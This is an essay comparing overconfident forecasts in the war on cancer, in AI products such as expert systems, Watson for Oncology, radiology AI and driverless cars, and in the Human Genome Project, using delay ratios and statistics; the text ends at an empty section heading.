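The best-known promise appeared on 9 December 1969 in *Mr. Nixon* (1969), a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* by the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer. The committee told President Nixon that he could cure cancer and asked, "Why don't we try to conquer cancer by America's 200th birthday?" It suggested that by then, in 1976, cancer could be as rare as smallpox, diphtheria and polio. Mary Lasker, who founded the committee, paid for the advertisement, according to KFF Health News.

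Members of Congress adopted the same date in September 1970, when they unanimously passed a resolution calling for a national crusade to conquer cancer by 1976, according to *Federal Support of Cancer Research* (McKenzie, 1971), a briefing for Congress. A panel of 26 consultants advising the Senate was more careful and named no year for a cure. It wanted an independent agency, modelled partly on NASA, with a budget rising from $400 million in 1972 to $1 billion in 1976, and predicted "extraordinary rewards" in return.

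The U.S. Congress's *National Cancer Act of 1971* was more modest still, with no promise of a cure and no deadline. Congress found only that new scientific leads "may significantly advance the time" when better prevention and treatment would be available. The act authorised about $1.6 billion over three years and 15 new cancer centres. Congress also rejected a separate cancer agency, leaving the National Cancer Institute inside the National Institutes of Health but letting it send its budget directly to the president.

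In January 1971 Nixon called for the kind of effort that "split the atom and took man to the moon", but he was more cautious when he signed the Act on 23 December. He called medical research "a notoriously uncertain enterprise" and said that he didn't want to raise false hopes (Cancer History Project, *Speeches, footage, and dispatches from Dec. 23, 1971*). In *Shooting for the Moon*, Aberlin places the January quotation at the signing, which makes Nixon sound more confident that day than he was.

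The 1976 deadline was largely a sales pitch, since the committee was asking for money in the next budget. Robert Cook-Deegan, a science historian, says in The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Sets A Goal* (2003) that the promise "was not really sincere". But Norman Sharpless, a later director of the National Cancer Institute, said many of those involved had expected a cure within five to ten years, probably because antibiotics had worked so quickly against infections.

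### Why a cure seemed close

The first reason was progress against childhood leukaemia, a cancer of the blood. In 1947 the Boston doctor Sidney Farber began giving children a drug that blocks folic acid, which dividing cells need. Several improved dramatically but relapsed within months. In the 1960s doctors combined several drugs, and some children survived for years. Farber, by then a past president of the American Cancer Society, told the campaigners that "we are so close to a cure for cancer".

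The advertisement's own figures should have given readers pause. Drugs could cure 4 of about 200 types of cancer, and another 37 drugs caused temporary remissions in 17 more. The campaigners were therefore extrapolating from 2 percent of cancers to all of them, in seven years. (Surgery and radiation cured many other patients. McKenzie reported that about one cancer patient in three survived.)

Researchers also hoped that viruses caused many human cancers, because a vaccine could then prevent them. They had found almost 100 viruses that caused cancer in animals. The institute ran a series of virus programmes from 1964 to 1978, and *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory* (Scheffler and Aviles, 2022) examines their history. The institute's contractors mass-produced suspect viruses and shipped them to laboratories around the country, according to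 the National Library of Medicine's *The Search for Cancer Viruses 1966* (2019). In 1975 The Cancer Letter, a newsletter on cancer policy, ran a headline saying that trials of an anticancer vaccine were due in three to four years.

That forecast is hard to score. A vaccine against hepatitis B, a virus that can cause liver cancer, did enter a large trial in 1978, but it came from research on hepatitis. The first vaccine against human papillomavirus, which causes nearly all cervical cancer, reached the public in 2006. Most cancers turned out not to be caused by viruses. The virus research still proved useful in a way that few people had planned. In 1976 Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues showed that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus had come from a normal chicken gene. Researchers then found that people have similar genes, which can cause cancer when they mutate.

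The third reason was the moon landing. In Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible*, Craig Thompson, then head of the cancer centre, explains that the analogy was flawed because NASA already had the physics it needed and faced an engineering problem, whereas cancer researchers lacked much of the basic science. Some scientists made this objection in 1971. Memorial Sloan Kettering reports that Benno Schmidt, who chaired the Senate's panel, recalled critics warning that the effort would waste money on applied research before anyone had the fundamental knowledge. He thought they were wrong, but they were right about the timing.

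### Many diseases, each able to evolve

Antibiotics were a poor model because bacteria are very different from human cells, so a drug can poison the bacteria and spare the patient's cells. Cancer cells are the patient's own cells with damaged genes. The damaged genes vary between cancers, and often between patients with the same cancer, so a drug that works against one type may do nothing against another.

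Tumours also evolve. When a cell divides, it sometimes makes a copying error that happens to protect it from a drug. Suppose a tumour has $N$ cells, a share $u$ of them can survive any one drug, and resistance to each drug arises independently. If doctors give $k$ drugs together, the expected number of cells that survive them all is

$$N \times u^k$$

A tumour about a centimetre across has roughly a billion cells. If one cell in ten million resists a given drug, about 100 cells will survive treatment with that drug alone. The tumour seems to vanish, but after 23 doublings the survivors have grown into about a billion resistant cells. This is why a drug can produce a remission without a cure. With two such drugs, only about one tumour of this size in 100,000 would contain a cell that resists both.

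The same arithmetic helps explain why drug combinations cured childhood leukaemia but so often failed against other cancers. If a tumour mutates faster, so that one cell in 10,000 resists each drug, then ten cells in a billion survive both. A tumour of a trillion cells would have 10,000 survivors. Resistance to one drug also isn't always independent of resistance to another, since some cells pump out many different drugs at once. In 1969 nobody could tell which of 200 cancers would behave like leukaemia.

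### New deadlines

In the 1980s the National Cancer Institute set a goal of halving cancer mortality by 2000, but it stopped mentioning the goal well before then. Two decades after signing the National Cancer Act, Nixon wrote in a statement reproduced by the Cancer History Project that cancer could still be conquered before the century ended. In 1996 the American Cancer Society suggested that the death rate could fall by 45 percent by 2013. It fell by only about a quarter, even measured from its peak in 1991.

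The institute set its boldest deadline in February 2003, when its director, Andrew von Eschenbach, announced a goal of eliminating "suffering and death" from cancer by 2015. He explained in Miller's interview *2015* (2003) that doctors would eliminate some cancers and turn others into chronic diseases, much like diabetes, but he didn't promise a cure. That October, he wrote in his introduction to the institute's budget request, "We will not fail!" (von Eschenbach, 2003). Cancer killed about 596,000 Americans in 2015.

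Von Eschenbach argued that knowledge was growing exponentially. He compared it to a penny that doubles every day, which is worth 64 cents after a week and more than $5 million after 30 days. As evidence, he cited the growth in published cancer papers from about 130,000 in 1971 to almost 1.5 million. But that is only three and a half doublings in 32 years, or one every nine years. At that pace, the total in 2015 would have been about two and a half times the total in 2003. More importantly, the cancer death rate in 2003 was only about 4 percent lower than in 1970, despite more than ten times as many papers. The number of papers measures how much research people do, and he had no evidence that deaths would fall in proportion to it.

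Cook-Deegan warned at the time that the goal would invite "regret in 2016". Von Eschenbach's two predecessors had avoided deadlines altogether.

In January 2016 President Obama called on America to become the country that "cures cancer once and for all". He put Vice President Joe Biden in charge of the Cancer Moonshot, a programme that aimed to make a decade of progress in five years. This is a clear promise of compressed progress, though its twofold speed-up is far milder than the tenfold one that Amodei describes for biology. Its main weakness was that nobody had defined a unit of progress. If progress were measured by the death rate, the annual decline would have had to double from 1.5 to about 3 percent, and it didn't. But the death rate is a harsh test, because a discovery made in 2017 could hardly have changed it by 2021.

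Biden relaunched the Moonshot as president in 2022 with a measurable goal of cutting the age-adjusted cancer death rate by at least half within 25 years. Meeting that goal would require the rate to fall by 2.7 percent a year. At the recent pace of 1.5 percent, it would be 31 percent lower by 2047, and halving it would take 46 years.

| Promise | Deadline | Delay ratio so far |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens Committee, 1969: conquer cancer | 1976 | At least 8.1 |
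| Congressional resolution, 1970: conquer cancer | 1976 | At least 9.3 |
| National Cancer Institute, about 1985: halve mortality | 2000 | At least 2.7 |
| American Cancer Society, 1996: cut death rate by 45 percent | 2013 | At least 1.8 |
| National Cancer Institute, 2003: end suffering and death | 2015 | At least 1.9 |
| Moonshot, 2016: a decade of progress in five years | 2021 | Not measurable |
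| Moonshot, 2022: halve death rate | 2047 | Not yet due; 1.8 at the recent pace |

The Moonshot lost its sponsor in the White House when Biden left office in January 2025. Congress had given the original programme $1.8 billion over seven years, which ran out in 2023. For fiscal year 2026 the Trump administration proposed cutting the National Cancer Institute's budget from about $7.2 billion to $4.5 billion. Congress refused and kept funding roughly level, but researchers still had trouble getting grants. In 2025 the institute began paying for several years of a grant at once, so the same budget covered fewer new projects. *Cancer statistics, 2026*, the American Cancer Society's annual report (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026), describes the proposed cuts as a threat to further progress.

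### Counting deaths and counting survivors

Cancer killed about 323,000 Americans in 1969, and Siegel and colleagues project 626,000 deaths in 2026. Most of that increase comes from a larger and older population. Statisticians therefore use an age-adjusted rate, which shows the share of people who would die if the mix of ages stayed the same. In 2023, cancer killed about 5,000 more Americans than in 2022, but the age-adjusted rate fell by 1.5 percent.

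The cancer death rate rose for two decades after the National Cancer Act of 1971. *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer* (Jemal, Ward and Thun, 2010) reports that the rate among men rose from 249.3 deaths per 100,000 in 1970 to 279.8 in 1990, and among women from 163.0 in 1970 to 175.3 in 1991. For both sexes together, it rose from about 199 in 1970 to a peak of 215 in 1991. It did not drop below its 1970 level until around 2001. By 2023 it had fallen to 141.4, which is 34 percent below the peak and 29 percent below the 1970 rate.

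Survival figures look better from the start. Among patients diagnosed in the mid-1970s, 49 percent were alive five years later, after allowing for other causes of death. This rose to 63 percent for those diagnosed in the mid-1990s and 70 percent for 2015 to 2021. But for two reasons, survival can rise even if no deaths are prevented.

Earlier diagnosis can raise five-year survival rates even when patients live no longer, an effect statisticians call lead-time bias. For example, a woman who is diagnosed at 67, when she has symptoms, and dies of cancer at 70 counts as a death within five years. If a scan had found the cancer at 63 but treatment hadn't helped, she would still have died at 70 but would count as a five-year survivor.

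Screening can also find tumours that would never have caused harm, which doctors call overdiagnosis. Suppose 1,000 people have dangerous cancers and 400 of them are alive after five years, for a survival rate of 40 percent. If screening finds another 1,000 people with harmless tumours, 1,400 of the 2,000 are alive and the rate rises to 70 percent, even though the same 600 people have died.

Prostate cancer shows how large the effect can be. Five-year survival rose from 68 percent in the mid-1970s to 97 percent in the mid-1990s, when a new blood test was finding many cancers without symptoms. But the trends Siegel and colleagues report imply that the death rate was still about 15 percent higher in 1996 than in 1976. It then fell a great deal, partly because of the test. Because of this effect, Siegel and colleagues regard mortality as a better measure of progress than survival.

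### The argument over losing the war

In 1986 John Bailar, a former editor of the institute's journal, and Elaine Smith used death rates to criticise the whole programme. *Progress against Cancer?*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, showed that the age-adjusted death rate from cancer had risen between 1950 and 1982 even though reported survival had improved. They accepted that treatment had improved for several uncommon cancers, but concluded that "we are losing the war against cancer" and that research should shift from treatment to prevention.

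Defenders of the programme objected that a single death rate left out too much. Lung cancer was rising because of cigarettes smoked decades earlier, which obscured declines in other cancers. Death rates also respond slowly to better treatment, since many people who died in 1982 had been diagnosed and treated years before. And saving children with leukaemia barely changes the rate for all cancers, because childhood cancer is rare, even though each child may gain 70 years of life.

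*Cancer Undefeated*, which Bailar published with Heather Gornik in 1997, reported that the cancer death rate had started to fall, but only by 1 percent from 1991 to 1994, and was still 6 percent higher than in 1970. It attributed the decline mainly to less smoking and earlier detection and called the effect of new treatments "largely disappointing". Barnett Kramer and Richard Klausner of the National Cancer Institute replied in the same journal with an article subtitled *Defeatism versus the Reality of Progress*.

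Bailar's measure was reasonable. The campaigners had promised to conquer cancer, and they would not have kept that promise if a decline in one cancer only offset a rise in another. But his critics were right that the measure was slow to show progress. The mortality rate peaked only five years after his first article, and most of its fall came after his second. Judged by mortality, the war on cancer looked like a failure in 1986 and now looks like a large but incomplete success.

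### Smoking, screening and treatment

Bailar's advice about prevention has held up well. *Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts, 1975-2020* (Goddard, Feuer and colleagues, 2024) uses computer models to estimate how many more Americans would have died of five common cancers without the advances of those years. For most of these cancers, it simulates care staying as it was in 1975. For lung cancer, it assumes that people kept smoking as they did before the US Surgeon General's warning in 1964.

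| Cancer | Deaths averted | Share from prevention and screening | Share from treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 3,450,000 | 98% | 2% |
| Breast | 1,030,000 | 25% | 75% |
| Colorectal | 940,000 | 79% | 21% |
| Prostate (from 1990) | 360,000 | 56% | 44% |
| Cervical | 160,000 | 100% | Negligible |
| All five | 5,940,000 | 80% | 20% |

The decline in smoking accounted for more than half of the cancer deaths averted, and it owed little to the search for a cure. The Surgeon General had warned about smoking seven years before the National Cancer Act, and the panel that wanted a NASA-style agency for cancer had estimated that ending smoking would prevent about 15 percent of cancer deaths.

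But the 20 percent figure understates what treatment can do. Excluding lung cancer, treatment accounts for about 46 percent of the deaths averted. The models cover five cancers that cause only 42 percent of cancer deaths, and they leave out leukaemia, testicular cancer and melanoma, where drugs have made some of their biggest gains. The estimate for lung cancer treatment covers only 2014 to 2020. Siegel and colleagues cite a separate estimate that better survival at each stage of disease prevented nearly 174,000 deaths from 2010 to 2019, and say treatment's contribution has been growing.

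### From idea to patient

Going from a promising drug to a reliable cure took longest for childhood leukaemia. Farber saw the first remissions in 1947. By the early 1970s, doctors at the best hospitals were curing about half of children with the most common type, and today about 90 percent survive at least five years. Much of the later improvement came from trials of better doses and combinations of existing drugs.

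Cisplatin, the drug that transformed the treatment of testicular cancer, came from an accidental discovery. In 1965 the biophysicist Barnett Rosenberg was studying how electric fields affect bacteria when he noticed that the bacteria had stopped dividing. The cause was platinum from his electrodes. Doctors began testing cisplatin, a platinum compound, in patients in the early 1970s, and in 1974 Lawrence Einhorn found that combining it with two other drugs could cure men whose testicular cancer had spread. Five-year survival for testicular cancer as a whole rose from 83 percent in the mid-1970s to 96 percent in the mid-1990s.

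Imatinib came from a deliberate search. In 1960 researchers in Philadelphia noticed an abnormal chromosome in patients with chronic myeloid leukaemia. Researchers did not establish until the 1980s that two genes had fused on this chromosome and were producing an overactive protein. Chemists then developed a drug to block the protein, and the first patient took it in 1998. In an early trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of 54 patients on an adequate dose. Five-year survival for this leukaemia has risen from 22 to 70 percent since the mid-1970s.

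Immunotherapy, which helps the immune system attack tumours, is an older idea that took much longer to work. The surgeon William Coley was injecting cancer patients with bacteria in the 1890s. The modern version began in 1987, when researchers identified CTLA-4, a molecule that restrains immune cells. James Allison showed in 1996 that blocking it could make tumours disappear in mice. Regulators approved ipilimumab, the first drug to block CTLA-4, for melanoma in 2011. After two decades with little change, deaths from melanoma fell by nearly 6 percent a year from 2013 to 2017. Since then the decline has slowed to 1.2 percent a year.

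| Treatment | First clue | First patients | US approval | Years from clue to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisplatin | 1965 | About 1971 | 1978 | 13 |
| Imatinib | 1960 | 1998 | 2001 | 41 |
| Ipilimumab | 1987 | 2000 | 2011 | 24 |

The bottleneck differed from drug to drug. Human testing took only 3 of imatinib's 41 years, so making everything before it ten times faster would have cut the total to 6.8 years. For ipilimumab, testing took 11 of 24 years, and the same improvement would have cut the total only to 12.3 years. These histories support Amodei's argument that trials are quick when a drug works very well, but they are three famous successes. Most cancer drugs that enter human trials fail, and faster laboratory work would help only if it also produced better candidates.

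### The four tests applied

Treatments for particular cancers have worked, some of them extremely well. Campaigners wanted a cure for cancer as a whole by 1976, but there still isn't one, and von Eschenbach acknowledged in 2003 that "cancer" is a name for "myriad diseases".

Campaigners made no promise about the price of treatment, but the Senate's panel put the cost of research at $1 billion for 1976. That would be a little under $6 billion today, less than the National Cancer Institute now spends each year. Cancer drugs have become expensive. Imatinib cost nearly $30,000 a year at its launch in 2001 and about $92,000 by 2012, although generic versions are now far cheaper.

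Throughout this period, many people have not received cancer tests and treatments already known to work. In 1971 the American Cancer Society estimated that earlier diagnosis and better use of existing treatments could have raised survival from one patient in three to one in two. In 2022 only 18 percent of Americans who qualified for lung cancer screening had been screened in the past year, even though screening lowers the odds of dying of lung cancer by 16 to 24 percent in people at high risk.

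The benefit has been large, but it came late and differed from the one promised in the advertisement. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the fall in death rates since 1991 has meant 4.8 million fewer cancer deaths. They also expect smoking to cause about 183,000 cancer deaths in 2026, or 29 percent of the total. Preventing those deaths would require no new discovery.

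## Artificial intelligence, 1980 to 2026

When AI researchers missed a deadline, they mostly picked a smaller goal, whereas cancer campaigners usually set a new deadline for the same one. Muehlhauser found only three predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992 in a collection of published forecasts. Companies in the 1980s promised programs that could do part of one specialist's job, and later companies promised a cancer adviser and a driverless car. These promises are easier to check than predictions of general intelligence because anyone can see whether a car has a driver.

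### Expert systems

The best-known expert system of the 1980s, R1, worked out how to put computers together. Digital Equipment, an American manufacturer, sold its VAX computers as sets of about 90 components, and orders often left out parts the machine needed. R1 added the missing parts and drew diagrams showing technicians where each part went.

The program consisted mainly of if-then rules. One rule, paraphrased from McDermott (1980), *R1*, assigned a disk drive with two ports to two controllers if the current task was assigning devices to controllers, the drive had no controller, and two controllers of the right type were free. R1 kept a description of the half-finished computer in memory. It looked for a rule whose conditions matched that description and carried out the rule's action, which changed the description so that a different rule matched. It repeated this until the computer was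 complete.

On average, any of three rules could follow a given rule, and an order took about 800 steps. A program that tried every sequence would have had to search about $3^{800}$ of them, the combinatorial explosion that had defeated earlier programs. R1 avoided this because its rules had such specific conditions that a matching rule was almost always the right one. But people had to supply the knowledge behind those conditions. McDermott spent five or six days learning the basics and wrote a first version from two manuals. Then, for four months, experts pointed out the program's mistakes and he corrected the rules.

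In late 1979 six experts checked R1's work on 50 orders and traced the mistakes to 12 faulty pieces of knowledge. McDermott fixed the rules and ran the same orders again, and all of them came out right. The rerun showed that these errors were easy to fix, but not how many others remained, since a new order could expose another.

Digital soon used R1, which it called XCON, on nearly every order. Muehlhauser quotes a standard textbook's estimate that by 1986 R1 was saving the company $40 million a year. That may be too high for R1 alone. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, attributes the figure to Digital and says it also covered a related system, while *Putting Knowledge to Work*, in Time, gives $25 million. The savings impressed other companies. IBM had 50 expert systems and expected the number to double each year, and the chemical company DuPont had 200 and expected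 2,000 by 1990. Senator's *Implications for AI Research* (2026) says businesses were investing about $1 billion a year by 1985.

Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who did most to promote expert systems, insisted that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional. Digital's expert system R1 grew from 772 rules in 1980 to about 6,200 in 1987, and staff had to change roughly half of them every year. At that size, they were making about a dozen changes every working day, any of which could interfere with other rules. By 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems.

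R1 was probably still a good investment. If each of those people cost $100,000 a year, the total was about $6 million, far less than the lower estimate of the savings. Most companies had much less to gain. By the textbook's figures, DuPont's systems saved about $100,000 each, so employing one full-time specialist per system would have cancelled out the savings. Specialists were also scarce, which drove up their wages.

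Expert systems also gave unreliable answers at the edges of their subject and couldn't learn when the world changed. Senator adds that they often handled only a small part of a professional's work. Even perfect automatic diagnosis would have saved doctors little time, because they spend most of it on other things. This is the bottleneck problem again, and it recurs with radiologists.

At a 1984 conference, the AI researcher Drew McDermott described a worst case in which the start-ups fail, the funding disappears and researchers rename their work. Most of this had happened by the end of the decade. Programmers kept using rules, but as a feature of databases and other ordinary software.

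### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers, following those based on vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors. The new machines would work by logical deduction. Given a definition of "grandmother" and the facts that Ann is Bob's mother and Bob is Carl's father, such a machine could deduce that Ann is Carl's grandmother. Deduction from a large store of facts takes a lot of computing, so the designers planned to run many processors in parallel.

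*Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project* (Haridi and Sundström) describes the project's goals as tools for "knowledge processing", which the planners expected to be in growing demand in the 1990s, and parallel computers fast enough to run them. The project cost 54 billion yen, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). The project alarmed Americans, and Feigenbaum called for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future".

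The engineers built parallel computers with about 1,000 processors in total, along with a programming language and an operating system for them, according to *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* by ICOT, the institute that ran the project. Some problems ran dozens to hundreds of times faster than on one processor. But specialists told the Los Angeles Times in 1989 that the project had veered away from artificial intelligence towards parallel processing and logic programming.

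Ehud Shapiro, a computer scientist whose work had influenced the project's programming language, thought the project had reached its technological goals. But Shapiro (1992) conceded that it had not shown logic programming to be better than the alternatives. He attributed this partly to the project's researchers developing applications themselves in an artificial setting, instead of leaving them to people who needed them. The *New York Times* was harsher, reporting in a story reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* that the project had missed many of its goals and failed to produce technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners.

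Ordinary computers had improved too quickly for the Fifth Generation project's special hardware to compete. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, says that most foreign researchers saw the lack of competitive hardware as the project's main failure, and notes that standard microprocessors kept getting faster every year. From the mid-1980s their performance grew by about 50 percent a year. At that rate, a special machine that starts out ten times as fast as an ordinary one loses its lead in less than six years. Intel and its competitors could spread the cost of each new chip over millions of customers, while the Fifth Generation had almost no customers. American companies that sold special computers for expert systems failed for the same reason.

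The planners were right that parallel computing would matter, but about twenty years early. Chip makers turned to it in the 2000s, when they could no longer make single processors much faster. Today's AI systems run on thousands of processors at once, but they use neural networks, which learn from examples, instead of the logic programs the Japanese engineers had in mind.

### Watson for Oncology

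In February 2011 IBM's Watson program beat two human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and the next day IBM said it expected to sell medical products based on Watson within 18 to 24 months. It announced the first ones in February 2013, meeting its deadline. That year an executive at WellPoint, an insurer working with IBM, said that Watson diagnosed lung cancer correctly 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for doctors.

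Hospitals had a different experience. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million on a Watson project and then shelved it. University auditors reported that the system was not in clinical use and did not work with the hospital's new electronic records. (The auditors were examining how the hospital had bought the system, and offered no opinion on the science.)

IBM developed a separate product, Watson for Oncology, with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York. A doctor entered a patient's details, and the program sorted possible treatments into those it recommended, those worth considering and those to avoid. Researchers tested it by counting how often it agreed with local specialists. It agreed with them for 93 percent of breast cancer patients at a hospital in Bangalore, but only 12 percent of stomach cancer patients in a Chinese study, partly because Chinese doctors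 used different drugs.

Neither number measures whether Watson helped patients. A specialist learns nothing new from a program that always agrees with them, and when the two disagree, finding out which is right requires a trial that tracks patients' outcomes. IBM sold the product without such a trial.

In 2018 the health news site STAT obtained internal IBM documents that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". The doctors had trained the program largely on patients they had made up, so it reproduced their preferences and couldn't learn from real results which treatments worked best. They also had to update it by hand when treatments changed, much like the staff who maintained R1. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell most of its health data business to an investment firm.

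*Jeopardy!* was a poor test of a medical adviser. Each clue has an agreed answer that somebody has already written down, and a player who is unsure can stay silent. In cancer treatment, the right answer may take years to emerge, the relevant facts are scattered through a patient's notes, and the doctor has to act even when unsure.

### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He said it was "completely obvious that within five years" deep learning, which uses large neural networks, would do better than radiologists. Keenable's *From Minsky to Musk, confident short-horizon AI forecasts keep outrunning reality* lists this as a missed forecast with a 2021 deadline. But Hinton immediately added that it might take ten years, so his deadline was November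 2026 under the rule of using the later date.

Hinton was right about some tasks. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to read mammograms found 29 percent more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it, and did 44 percent less reading. But most AI tools in hospitals detect one kind of problem, such as a bleed in the brain, whereas a radiologist has to notice anything that might be wrong. If "do better than radiologists" covers all the work of reading scans, the delay ratio is at least 1.0 by Hinton's later date and at least 2.0 by his earlier one.

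Hinton's advice was much worse than his forecast. In 2025 American radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training places, and radiologists earned about $520,000 on average, according to Deena Mousa in the magazine *Works in Progress*. The *New York Times* reported that year that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55 percent more than in 2016, and that they were using over 250 AI models. Hinton told the paper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

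Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on tasks such as talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. By the formula for bottlenecks, even instant and perfect image reading would make a radiologist about 1.6 times as productive ($1/(1 - 0.36)$). That could still eliminate many jobs if the number of scans stayed the same. But demand has been growing, and faster reading gives doctors a reason to order more scans.

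Training a radiologist takes about five years after medical school. If American hospitals had followed Hinton's advice in 2017, they would have run out of new radiologists around 2022, during a shortage.

### Driverless cars

In 1983 the US Defense Department's research agency began an AI programme with a self-driving vehicle as one of its main tests. It gave up on the vehicle at the end of 1987. Google started its own self-driving car project in 2009, and within a few years its cars were driving well enough on public roads that companies began predicting when self-driving cars would arrive.

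In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. General Motors said in 2017 that it would launch a driverless taxi service in big cities in 2019. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, announced in 2018 that it would have up to 20,000 new cars within two years of production, potentially enough for a million trips a day. Keenable quotes Elon Musk as saying in April 2019 that "next year for sure" Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road.

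| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, 2012: ordinary people can ride | 2017 | October 2020, near Phoenix | 1.6 |
| General Motors, 2017: city taxi service | End of 2019 | June 2022, in San Francisco | 2.2 |
| Waymo, 2018: capacity for a million trips a day | End of 2020 | Not yet | At least 3.2 |
| Musk, 2019: a million robotaxis | End of 2020 | Not yet | At least 4.5 |

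The first two ratios make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because they count a small service in one area as success. General Motors also stopped funding its taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. In October 2023 one of its taxis had dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and California had suspended the company's permit. Tesla began its service in Austin in June 2025 with safety drivers, although Musk had said there would be nobody in the car.

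Waymo now runs a real robotaxi business. By September 2026 its service was open to the public in 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it began adding nearly 250 square miles to its service areas (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger 2026) lists Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleets by city, which add up to at least 3,600 cars.

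The best recent figures come from California's regulator. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, about 51,000 a day and 50 percent more than a year earlier. California has nearly 60 percent of the fleet, so if Waymo's cars elsewhere are equally busy, the company gives a little under 90,000 rides a day nationwide, about 9 percent of the number it mentioned in 2018.

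That is a lot of taxi rides but a very small share of all driving. Waymo's cars covered 33 million miles in California from July to September, roughly one mile for every 2,500 that people drove in the state. The cars had no passenger aboard for nearly half of their miles, which makes each ride more expensive to provide. Although they no longer need drivers, they stopped for help from Waymo's remote staff about once every 200 miles.

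### Why rare situations took so long

In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98.2 percent of the 2,849 miles, while they worked the accelerator and brake. It was another 25 years before the public could hail a car with nobody at the wheel, though someone looking at that percentage in 1995 could easily have concluded that the steering was nearly finished.

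Developers fix common problems first because they meet them constantly. A test fleet that drives 100,000 miles a week would meet a situation that arises once every 1,000 miles about 100 times a week, but one that arises once every 10 million miles only about every two years. If making a car ten times safer means finding problems that are ten times rarer, it takes about ten times as much driving. At a constant fleet size, the last tenfold improvement then takes about 90 percent of the total time. Companies can shorten this with bigger fleets and computer simulations, but a simulation contains only situations that somebody has imagined or recorded.

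Proving that a car is safe takes a long time as well. If fatal accidents happen at a rate of $r$ per mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is

$$P = e^{-rn}$$

Crashes kill about 1.1 people per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars have a lower death rate, a company must drive them so far without a death that cars as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of doing the same. That distance is $n = \ln(20)/r$, where $r$ is the human death rate per mile, or about 275 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. At its present pace, Waymo covers that distance in about two years in California alone.

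Less severe crashes are more common, so evidence about them accumulates sooner. By September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver, and the company reported about 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. This is Waymo's own comparison, but the difference is too large to dismiss easily. Driverless taxis therefore seem to be delivering their main promised benefit, on a small scale.

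### From demonstration to product

In most of these cases, people saw a successful demonstration and assumed a product would soon follow, as Dostert had with machine translation in 1954. But a product has to be much more reliable than a demonstration, as R1's 800 steps show. If each step had been right 99.9 percent of the time and errors had been independent, only 45 percent of orders would have been correct. To get 95 percent of orders right, each step needed to be right about 99.994 percent of the time.

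The Fifth Generation fits this pattern least well, since cheaper computers would have overtaken it even with flawless software. R1 was a real product, but buyers thought its success showed what expert systems could do for everyone.

The missing reliability matters less when someone can catch the mistakes. Digital could put R1 to work within about a year of starting because a technician could notice a faulty diagram and order another cable. A radiologist can overrule a program that misreads a scan. A passenger in the back seat of a driverless car can do very little about a mistake, and driverless cars took the longest to deploy.

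## The Human Genome Project, 1985 to 2026

Driverless cars were late because engineers took longer than they expected to make them safe. The Human Genome Project produced its sequence of human DNA two years early. But its leaders had also forecast a revolution in medicine, which hadn't happened by 2020, the latest date they gave for it.

### Reading the sequence

DNA is a long molecule made of four chemical units, which biologists write as letters. The human genome, the complete set of human DNA, has about three billion letters. Genes, the stretches that carry instructions for making proteins, are a small part of it. In 1985 American scientists began discussing whether to read the whole genome. Many objected that nobody had the technology and that the project would take money from other research.

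Francis Collins, who led the American side of the project from 1993, recalls in *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (1999) that the planners allowed 15 years and $3 billion. Work began in October 1990. In 1998 the leaders moved the deadline for the sequence up from 2005 to 2003, and in April 2003 they announced its completion. According to *Association Claims in the Sequencing Era*, the project took 13 years, a delay ratio of 0.9, and cost $3 billion.

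The 2003 sequence lacked about 8 percent of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the machines of the time couldn't read. Other researchers didn't fill these gaps until 2022. If completion is dated to 2022, the ratio is 2.1, though the missing parts contained few known genes.

In 1990 there was very little reason to be confident that the project would succeed, as Collins, McKusick and Jegalian admit in *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*. Its leaders began with rough maps of the genome and with smaller genomes, such as those of bacteria and yeast, while engineers improved the machines. Sequencing, like making solar panels, repeats the same small job millions of times, so each improvement sped up all the remaining work. Competition also helped. In September 1999 a private company, Celera, began sequencing the genome by a faster method, and in June 2000 Celera and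 the public project both announced working drafts.

### What the leaders promised

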